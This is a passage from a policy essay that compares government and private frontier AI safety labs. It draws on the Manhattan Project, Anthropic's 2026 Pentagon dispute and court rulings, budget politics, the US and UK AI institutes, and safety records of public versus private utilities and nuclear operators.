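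His departure had little effect on the project, partly because of secrecy. Security officials suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues. They heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Groves also kept most staff from learning more than their own jobs required. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on publicly stated terms. The petition went through official channels and probably never reached Truman.

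The project had reasons to continue besides momentum. The United States was still at war with Japan, and many scientists who stayed believed that the bomb would end the war sooner. The government had also never promised them that it would stop if Germany failed to build one. A safety lab could lose its purpose in the same way, without anyone breaking a promise. A government might build a powerful model to study its dangers, and by the time the researchers concluded that it was too dangerous to keep, the military might have found a use for it. Researchers could resign, as Rotblat did, but the lab would still have the model.

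### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A private company can refuse to work with the military, and Anthropic did so in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

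According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious, and it thought existing law did not address the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible.

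On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier that might expose it to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

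Amodei replied on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, including non-military business.

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* that OpenAI accepted "any lawful purpose" but said its agreement contained the same two limits, and that it later mentioned a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions. Kahn found it unclear how the limits could coexist with such a broad permission, and suggested that the agreement might simply refer to existing law and military policy.

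OpenAI's technical terms may matter more than the wording of its contract. It kept control of its safeguards, ran its models through the cloud, and involved its own security-cleared staff. Anthropic's restrictions were only contractual. It could not directly see how the Pentagon was using Claude or enforce the terms by technical means. A company that cooperates might therefore have more influence over how the military uses its models than one that relies on a strict contract, provided it is willing to use that influence.

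The Pentagon cancelled a two-year contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In September, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had already left Anthropic. The Pentagon expected to move the rest by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

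### The court rulings

Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the company sued in two courts because the Pentagon had made separate designations under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one designation in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair process. By then, the Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It had also granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the disputed restrictions were in force. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

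The federal appeals court in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a conflict.

On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quoted Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude performing national-security tasks. The Pentagon abandoned a different worry in California, that Anthropic could secretly access a model it had already delivered. A developer can shape a new version during training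 without that access. But Judge Lin had found no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law, when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. Anthropic ended the year with one victory and one defeat, and the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own work.

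### Could a government lab have refused?

The head of a government lab who refused the Pentagon's terms could resign in protest or complain to Congress, but the president could appoint someone more cooperative. The lab would have no customers to fall back on and could hardly sue the government for punishing its opinions. Anthropic could sue on those grounds because it is a private company with a constitutional right to free speech.

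Anthropic could also afford to refuse. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million, the contract would have averaged $50 million every six months, about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A company that depended on defence contracts might have given in.

The dispute was also public, whereas the same disagreement in a government lab might have ended with a classified memo. The court record includes emails between Amodei and a senior Pentagon official. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, was among those who urged the full appeals court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

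But Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting a frontier model. Hegseth had told the company in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's deal came three days later. OpenAI may have secured meaningful limits, so the refusal might still have influenced what the Pentagon accepted. If it did not, Anthropic lost its say over the military's use of AI and little else changed. The company has made much the same argument against pausing on its own.

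The punishment may also affect companies that were not involved. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the September ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A smaller developer that watched the dispute might remove its restrictions before anyone asked.

Anthropic's independence also depended on the courts. Kahn thought that Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic could do catastrophic damage if it stood, because many of Anthropic's customers also worked for the military and investors such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia might have had to sell their stakes. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether Anthropic could have resisted that. The workshop participants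 had put the chance of legal compulsion at only 3 per cent, but they were asked about forcing a company to build a new system, not to hand over an existing one.

A company therefore seems better able than a government lab to resist security agencies, at least while it is rich and the courts will protect it. But the dispute was about military use, and refusing a customer is easier than stopping research that the company's whole business depends on. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue and political favour for its principles, but weaker evidence that it would stop training a dangerous model.

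### The case for letting the agencies in

Security agencies could also make a lab safer. A foreign government that steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it however it likes. Anthropic no longer commits to guarding against such theft on its own. Government agencies have more experience dealing with foreign spies and can investigate staff in ways a company can't.

The agencies' protection isn't perfect. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union despite Groves's precautions, and the NSA failed to protect its own hacking tools. But without the agencies' help, a lab would be reckless to train models more dangerous than any company's.

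The agencies also know about threats that a lab could not discover itself. They may know which groups are trying to make biological weapons and what is holding them back, so they could tell researchers which model abilities would help those groups most. Without that information, a lab might spend years testing for the wrong dangers. The lab could use this advice without giving the agencies control over its research, although they might want something in return.

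Company resistance also raises the question of who should decide how a country fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Altman's point about unelected executives also applies. People who admire Anthropic's restrictions might feel differently about a company that refused to let the military defend an ally, or that let it use AI only against countries its chief executive disliked.

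This is a strong argument against letting suppliers control military policy, but a much weaker one for punishing a supplier that declines to sell. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it move to another company's models. Anthropic's lawyer argued in the appeals court that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could just not buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Lin also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

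A government lab probably shouldn't have a veto over military policy either. But whoever decides how soldiers use a model doesn't also have to control what researchers conclude about its safety. A legislature could give the lab its own budget, keep military projects out of the lab, and let its director publish safety findings after a short security review with a fixed deadline. Security agencies could then protect the lab's models and advise it on threats, but they couldn't suppress a warning unless the legislature changed the rules.

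## How do elections and annual budgets affect a long safety programme?

A legislature that protects a lab from the security agencies still has to pay for it, usually one year at a time, and its members face an election every few years. Safety research could take decades, and if it succeeds, nobody can point to the disaster that the lab prevented. The cost appears in this year's budget, but the benefit may arrive after the politicians who funded the lab have left office.

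An official who wants to be re-elected has a reason to spend less on prevention than it is worth. The best evidence of how voters treat such spending comes from floods and hurricanes.

### Relief and preparedness

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 across 3,141 counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings, disaster damage, and how well the president's party had done there before.

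Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, and the party gained one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness had no measurable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

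Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. That saved $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences keep reducing damage in later cycles, but they wear out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. Assuming 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent depreciation a year, the savings shrink by about a third each cycle and total about $15 for each dollar spent.

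That figure is an average, so if the government built the most urgent defences first, the next one would save less. But preparedness would still pay for itself unless the estimate were about fifteen times too high.

Delay does not seem to be the main reason voters ignored preparedness, because they gave no credit even for projects that the government started and finished within one presidential term. They rewarded money paid directly to individuals, but not relief that benefited everyone, such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage, so many voters may never have heard about the flood defences.

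However, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises research from 2022, concludes that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings could be true, since people can want flood defences without choosing a president on that basis. A politician who knows that prevention is the better investment may still choose relief to please voters.

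### How much of this applies to AI

The $15 estimate doesn't apply to AI. Storms come back to the same places, so researchers can compare the damage before and after a county builds defences. Nobody has a record like that for AI catastrophes.

The finding about voters applies better, because a safety lab doesn't send anybody a cheque and protects people whether or not they have heard of it. However, Healy and Malhotra studied mostly local projects that attracted little attention. Many voters are already anxious about AI, so a president might get more credit for a national safety lab than for a levee.

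Politicians will also pay for prevention after a shock. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government gave large grants to fire departments, mostly to prepare for terrorism. Including those grants, preparedness spending rose from $1.75 per person before the 2000 election to $3.55 before the 2004 election. Without them, it fell from $1.59 to $0.53. Similarly, if the first serious AI accident is a cyberattack, a government lab might have plenty of money to study hacking and very little to study deception.

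Politicians may have less reason to interfere with a lab's research if they expect no votes from it, provided they fund it at all. Counties that had supported the president's party received more disaster relief, but Healy and Malhotra found no such favouritism in preparedness spending, which voters tend not to reward.

### The American and British institutes

Neither the American nor the British AI institute trains frontier models, but both have been through changes of government. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute the same week. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as he had promised in his campaign. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), the institute was by then testing new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, but it was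 temporary and Congress had never written it into law.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute survived under another name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The change of mandate was more important. In 2024 the institute's mission was to "identify and mitigate AI safety risks", but none of the six points in the new mission mentions safety. The centre would be industry's main contact in government, assess foreign competitors, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

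The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the emphasis on evaluating models. But its new mission was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". This focus fits poorly with the frontier argument, which is largely about dangers that nobody can demonstrate until models become more capable.

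Trump's campaign to call AI "Super Intelligence" led to a second renaming in 2026. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, described the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" during a nationwide halt to flights. This time the mandate hardly changed. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost identical to the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI". (NIST is the standards agency that houses the centre.)

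The centre's staffing was less stable than its mission. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the government hired and fired a director within days in April. According to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. By August, the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why.

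The federal AI security centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In June 2026, a House committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. Both parties supported the centre but were slow to agree on its funding.

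The British institute has done better. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023, and it has continued under two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer, who took office in 2024, and his successor, Andy Burnham.

In February 2025, Starmer's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a new team to study criminal misuse. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported worries that the institute was turning from safety towards national security. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, replied in effect that security had been its focus from the start. Kyle narrowed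 the mandate, but the institute went on testing models for the most serious dangers.

Its leadership has been much steadier than the American centre's. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer under Starmer, became vice-chair under Burnham in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Its funding has also lasted. The technology department, DSIT, planned £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. In October, HM Treasury announced another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

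The British institute has lasted because three prime ministers wanted to keep it, not because it has legal protection. It is only a part of DSIT, and ministers could reorganise it at any time. The extra £120 million also suggests that politicians can sometimes see an advantage in paying for prevention, at least when they can announce it as protecting the country.

### The Super Collider

A lab training frontier models would need billions, which neither institute has ever asked for. The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator planned for a tunnel 87 kilometres around beneath Texas, also needed billions. President Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate was above $11 billion, the Cold War had ended, and Congress was trying to reduce the deficit.

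Congress voted on the project's funding every year, which gave opponents a new chance to cancel it each time. The House tried to cancel it in 1992, but the Senate saved it. In October 1993, the House rejected it again by 282 to 143, and Congress ended the project even though President Clinton supported it. By then, the government had spent about $2 billion, and workers had dug more than 22 kilometres of tunnel.

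The Superconducting Super Collider lost political support once its site was chosen. About half the states bid to host it, and after Texas won in 1988, the others had less reason to pay for it. The House voted to cancel the collider in June 1993, but that same month it kept NASA's space station by a single vote, helped by the station's contractors in many states. A government AI lab could protect itself by spreading its contracts in the same way, but it would then be choosing sites and suppliers partly for political reasons.

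A cancelled AI lab would leave more behind than the Super Collider did. An unfinished collider produces no physics, whereas a lab could publish useful research from its first year. But the lab would also leave frontier models that somebody would have to guard, a danger that the collider's empty tunnel did not pose, and many of its researchers would probably join AI companies.

The lab would also have done much of the harm before it closed. In the rough condition for training, p × G > A, the harm (A) comes from accelerating AI when the lab trains its models, while the benefit of its research (G) builds up over years. Suppose the lab has a one-in-ten chance of losing its political support each year. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the benefit were three times the harm and came only at the end of the decade, the lab would barely be worth starting. Earlier discoveries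 would improve those odds, but the risk of losing political support would still lower p, even if the lab's staff never stopped caring about safety.

### Budget years and model releases

American agencies usually start preparing a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. At one frontier release every 49 days, a leading company would have released about eighteen more models by the end of that year. A government lab would have to guess what computers and experiments it would need for models that nobody had built yet.

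Glenn Lockwood, who works on AI infrastructure and previously worked in government supercomputing, responded in October 2024 to a Vanderbilt University proposal for a publicly owned AI industry. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, he complained that position papers are often about six months behind events. A government would hardly notice such a delay, he wrote, but it is "an eternity in the AI industry".

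He also asked what would happen to the computers when Congress failed to pass a budget. During one such failure, he was paid only because he worked for a contractor that could cover his salary. His question became more pressing in the autumn of 2025, when much of the federal government shut down for 43 days, nearly as long as the gap between two frontier releases. Even without a shutdown, Congress often passes temporary budgets that keep agencies at roughly the previous year's funding and generally prevent them from starting new projects.

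Lockwood thought hiring was an even bigger obstacle. To compete with the companies, the government would have to pay AI researchers more than it pays the president and offer them a workplace that moved fast enough to keep them. He also doubted that government supercomputers were reliable enough for a full frontier training run, and wanted to see one finish training a trillion-parameter model rather than run only a few steps for a paper.

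Lockwood's job gives him a reason to favour industry, and he admitted that he was not an expert in AI or policy. He mainly criticised the government owning everything itself, and he praised the Department of Energy's supercomputing programmes, which rely on contractors to run the laboratories and build the machines. A safety lab organised that way could probably survive a short shutdown on money it had already received, and could pay its staff more flexibly, but it would still depend on Congress to fund its next machine.

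### Investors' horizons and voters'

Members of the House of Representatives face voters every two years, American presidents every four, and British governments at least every five. Companies face even shorter deadlines. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little notice, the company now reports its results every quarter, and its shareholders can sell on any trading day.

Investors who can sell tomorrow may still care about the distant future. Anthropic's offering price valued it at more than twenty times its annualized third-quarter revenue. People who paid that price were counting on profits many years away, and the share price rises today if investors come to expect larger future profits. A politician who funds research that will produce results in 2040 gets no comparable reward now. Lockwood also pointed out that companies last much longer than presidencies. But investors look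 ahead to the company's profits, which don't include most of the value of preventing a catastrophe.

A company can let its leaders plan further ahead, as Anthropic did by giving its founders enough votes to overrule shareholders. But it can't secure its income this way, because customers can still switch to a better model. A government can't postpone elections, but it has more control over a lab's income. It can promise ten years of funding that doesn't depend on customers, although a later legislature can withdraw it.

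### What insulation gives up

Several public bodies have some protection from elections and annual budgets. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve terms of up to 14 years. The bank pays its costs mostly from interest on its investments, so it doesn't need Congress to approve its funding each year. These protections are meant to stop politicians from cutting interest rates before an election and causing inflation after it.

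In exchange, voters give up direct control over decisions that affect their jobs and mortgages. This is easier to accept because anyone can check the inflation figures every month. A safety lab has no equivalent figure. An equally protected lab whose leaders lost interest in safety, or chose bad research projects, might continue for years before anyone outside could be sure that something was wrong.

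Long appointments also need legal protection against dismissal. The FBI director has a ten-year term, meant to outlast any one president, but President Clinton dismissed one director in 1993 and President Trump dismissed another in 2017.

Multi-year funding is easier to arrange. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomed Britain's first multi-year research budget since 2022 because it made planning easier. But under such a budget, the legislature gives up some of its power to redirect the money, and the lab has to work with an old estimate of what it needs. DSIT's plan gave the AI Security Institute £240 million over four years, and a year later the Treasury decided to increase that by half.

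CERN's treaty offers stronger protection, since one country's election can't close the laboratory, but members can still leave or press to pay less. Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983. In 1996, when Germany wanted to pay less because of the cost of reunification, CERN had to cut its budget and borrow to keep building the Large Hadron Collider.

CERN's members also give up speed and sole control. Physicists began planning the Large Hadron Collider in 1984, the members approved it in 1994, and it first ran in 2008. Physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012, a discovery many had expected to come from the Super Collider. Roughly level funding suits scientists who can spend a decade building one machine and then use it for decades. A lab that trained frontier models would need much more money every few years, and its members would have to agree to each increase before the companies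 moved further ahead.

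## Have public operators of dangerous technology been safer than private ones?

No government has trained a frontier model for safety research, so nobody can compare a government safety lab's record with Anthropic's. But governments and companies have both run power stations, waterworks and nuclear plants for decades, sometimes under the same laws. Economists also have a theory of when each should do better.

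### Who has a reason to cut corners?

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a company to do it. Their main example was prisons. The choice matters because a contract cannot cover everything the government cares about. Nobody can write down in advance every situation in which a guard may use force, for example, so whoever controls the prison decides in the cases the contract does not cover. If a contract could cover everything, the choice would hardly matter, because the government could hold a company and its own employees to the same terms.

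In their model, a manager can make two kinds of effort. Effort e cuts costs by c(e) but lowers quality by b(e) without breaking the contract, as when a prison hires less experienced guards. Effort i improves the service, adding β(i) in value after any extra expense. Both also take the manager's time, worth e and i.

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone. The owner keeps the whole saving, c(e), and has no reason to count the harm, b(e), so they cut too much. To be paid for an improvement, the owner has to negotiate with the government, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. The owner therefore gets half of β(i) and does too little to improve quality.

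A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of improvement. The government bears any loss of quality, so it will only reward the saving minus the harm, c(e) − b(e). It doesn't have to reward the manager much, because it could hire someone else to carry out part of the idea. The manager gets λ/2 of the gain, where λ is the share that depends on keeping that manager. A manager who is easy to replace therefore has little reason to try either kind of improvement.

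Suppose that $e million of effort to cut costs saves $20√e million, that $i million of effort to improve quality adds $20√i million of quality, and that λ is one half. The private owner cuts costs until another dollar of effort saves only a dollar. At that point the owner has put in $100 million of effort and saved $200 million. If every dollar saved does 80 cents of harm, the public loses $160 million of quality. Subtracting that harm and the effort from the savings leaves society $60 million worse off. The public manager gets only a quarter of any net gain, and so barely cuts costs. The table gives the gains to society after subtracting effort and harm.

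| Harm per dollar saved | Operator | Gain from cutting costs | Gain from improving quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | Private | −$60m | $75m | $15m |
| 80 cents | Public | $1.75m | $43.75m | $45.5m |
| 20 cents | Private | $60m | $75m | $135m |
| 20 cents | Public | $28m | $43.75m | $71.75m |

With these numbers, the private operator is better as long as saving a dollar does less than about 63 cents of harm. Hart and colleagues reached similar conclusions without choosing particular numbers. They found that private provision is better when cutting costs does little damage, as with rubbish collection. When the damage nearly cancels the savings, public provision is better if improvements matter little or public managers are hard to replace.

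They thought prisons probably belonged in the public group, though they had little evidence. In one Tennessee comparison, a private prison reported 214 injuries in 15 months, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state still rated all three prisons highly and thought they might be recording injuries differently.

### How well a frontier lab fits

Hart and colleagues noted that regulation can be treated as an incomplete contract, so their theory can also describe a company that trains AI under government rules. A law can require the company to test a model's hacking ability before releasing it. It can't easily specify how long testers should look for dangers nobody has thought of, or how many strange results they should investigate before training continues. A company could save weeks by skipping that work and still obey every rule. If the work mattered a great deal, the theory implies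 that a public lab would be better.

Their argument for public armed forces also applies to AI training. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason. If a company owned the nuclear weapons, the government would have to wait until the company clearly broke its contract before it could act, which might be too late. Likewise, an official could halt a suspicious training run at a government lab, while a company might be entitled to continue until it had broken a rule.

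The case for private provision is that a safety lab exists to discover better methods, and the public manager in the model has little incentive to do so. Hart and colleagues favoured private weapons manufacturers partly because innovation is especially important in weapons design. The best AI researchers are hard to replace, which should give them more bargaining power, but civil service pay rules might prevent a government lab from paying them accordingly.

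The model fits Anthropic poorly in other respects. Anthropic mostly sells to businesses that can switch suppliers, whereas the model's buyer is a government locked into one. In the model, competition makes private supply ideal if customers can judge quality. Anthropic's customers can judge whether its AI models write working code, but not the risk of a catastrophe. The model also assumes that saving a dollar never causes more than a dollar of harm. Skipping a test that would have prevented a disaster could cause thousands of dollars of harm for each dollar saved, which makes the private owner's incentives look even worse.

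The theory is also too favorable to governments. Its basic version assumes that officials want exactly what society wants and would therefore refuse to save money in ways that cause harm. Hart and colleagues also considered officials who take bribes or give jobs to supporters, but not officials who want to win a race. In the years before the Challenger disaster, the government wanted more shuttle flights than NASA could safely manage. Managers of a public lab have less to gain from cutting corners, but this protects the public only if their superiors don't want corners cut.

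### Pollution and drinking water

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities under the same American environmental laws. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011. About 11 per cent of the plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals were public. It also covers 4,277 water utilities, 89 per cent of them public, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. The estimates control for differences between states and years, each facility's earlier violations, and local poverty and unemployment.

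Public facilities broke the rules more often. In a given year, about 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals were violating the Clean Air Act in some way, and public ownership raised a facility's chance of this by about one percentage point. About 5 per cent had a high-priority violation, usually a failure to meet pollution standards, and public ownership raised that chance by about the same amount. Public water utilities had 14 per cent more health violations than private ones, such as too much of a contaminant in the water, and 29 per cent more monitoring violations, such as failing to take samples on time.

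The monitoring result is probably the most informative of these. A utility may exceed a contaminant limit because its river is dirty, but taking samples on time depends mostly on management. Failing to take them is also the closest equivalent to an AI lab skipping its own safety tests.

The evidence that regulators punish public operators less is weaker. Among facilities that had violated the Clean Air Act, public ones were about 20 per cent less likely than private ones to be fined. The differences in other sanctions, and in formal action against water utilities, were small enough to be due to chance.

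Konisky and Teodoro offer a political explanation. A company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise rates or taxes. The public itself pays any fine on a public agency, and a regulator can't close a town's only water supply. Public agencies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court when it tried to build the Tellico Dam in violation of environmental law, but Congress then granted it an exemption.

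These differences are modest, and may come partly from public hospitals and utilities taking on work nobody else wants. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of large polluter to their Clean Air Act comparison, the difference between public and private operators was no longer statistically significant. Regulators can be lenient with companies too. *Profiting from Pollution*, a law review article covering hundreds of emissions violations over several decades, argues that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) doesn't penalise polluters effectively.

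Most of the public facilities were also local. Only 15 of the 346 public power plants and 73 of the 3,797 public water utilities were federal. A national AI lab would have much more powerful political allies than a town waterworks, and its regulator might answer to the same president. Konisky and Teodoro's theory implies that enforcement would then be even harder, but their data aren't enough to confirm this.

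### Nuclear reactors under new owners

A well-known study of nuclear power seems to favour private ownership even more strongly. Around 2000, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the ones utilities kept. This comparison removes any trend that affected the whole industry.

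Hausman found that safety had, if anything, improved at the reactors that changed hands. They had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors were also producing much more electricity than before, so the improvement apparently did not come from running them less.

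Her explanation was that accidents had become more expensive for the owner. The new owners produced power cheaply and sold it at the market price, so they lost a lot of profit every day a reactor was shut. The old utilities had less to lose because they charged regulated prices based on their costs.

The result may not be reliable. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis after correcting what they considered errors in its data and methods. The effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and it was not significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms. Neither the original analysis nor the repeat found the decline in safety that opponents of the sales had feared.

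The reactors in the study mostly passed from companies with a weak profit motive to companies with a strong one, rather than from public to private ownership. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney, 2019) describes the sellers as regulated, investor-owned utilities. For the frontier argument, the study is therefore evidence about whether a stronger profit motive makes a dangerous technology more dangerous, and it suggests that it need not.

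But Hausman argued that profit encouraged safety because a strong regulator could shut down an unsafe plant, and she warned that the result might not hold under weaker rules. AI companies face no such regulator. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government block a dangerous model, but it isn't law. Hausman also couldn't measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she used minor incidents to indicate it. She noted that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

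Other nuclear research suggests that regulators make some difference. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors that had taken 10 per cent longer to get a licence later reported about 4 per cent fewer minor safety incidents. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that doubling an inspector's experience raised a plant's emergency training scores by only 0.3 percentage points.

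For safety, an overseer's power to give orders may matter more than its power to investigate. France's reactors belong to EDF, a company the state controls. Since 2006, local commissions have been able to investigate safety problems at the plants and inform residents, but *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017) noted that they have no direct power over plant managers. *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, a later paper by the same economists, found that this monitoring made plants better at reporting their own problems but had little or no direct effect on safety.

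### The Atomic Energy Commission

The American government once used the same agency to promote and regulate nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the country's nuclear programme from the Manhattan Project and made the material for bombs. From 1954 it also had to encourage private companies to build reactors and make sure those reactors were safe.

These jobs conflicted. A strict safety rule could make reactors more expensive and frighten the public, slowing the industry the commission was supposed to create. At public hearings in 1972, scientists from the AEC's own laboratories expressed doubts about the systems meant to cool a reactor in an emergency, and critics accused the commission of having downplayed those doubts.

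The AEC's credibility suffered even when it tried to study the danger seriously. It recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineer, to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was. American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes his plan to add up the probabilities of countless chains of failures. Stephen Hanauer, a senior AEC safety adviser, was persuaded but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study introduced a method that nuclear engineers still use. But because the AEC needed public support for reactors, a reassuring answer was bound to look self-serving.

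A government safety lab could have the same problem. If it trained a powerful model and then reported that the risks were manageable, outsiders would have to ask whether it would have reported unmanageable risks if it had found them.

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. According to *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (Rothwell, 1992), one new agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over the development of nuclear power, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over public health and safety. Separating the two roles did not immediately make the new regulator competent. Rothwell wrote that a series of accidents and a rapidly changing industry overwhelmed the NRC's staff.

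Separation can also weaken over time. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) reported that Congress ordered the NRC in 2024 to rewrite its mission statement to reflect nuclear energy's benefits to society, and attributed the change to growing recognition of those benefits. The same year, France merged its nuclear safety authority with the institute that gave it technical advice. Lorino's *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France* asked whether the reform was putting cost and speed ahead of safety.

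### Rocky Flats

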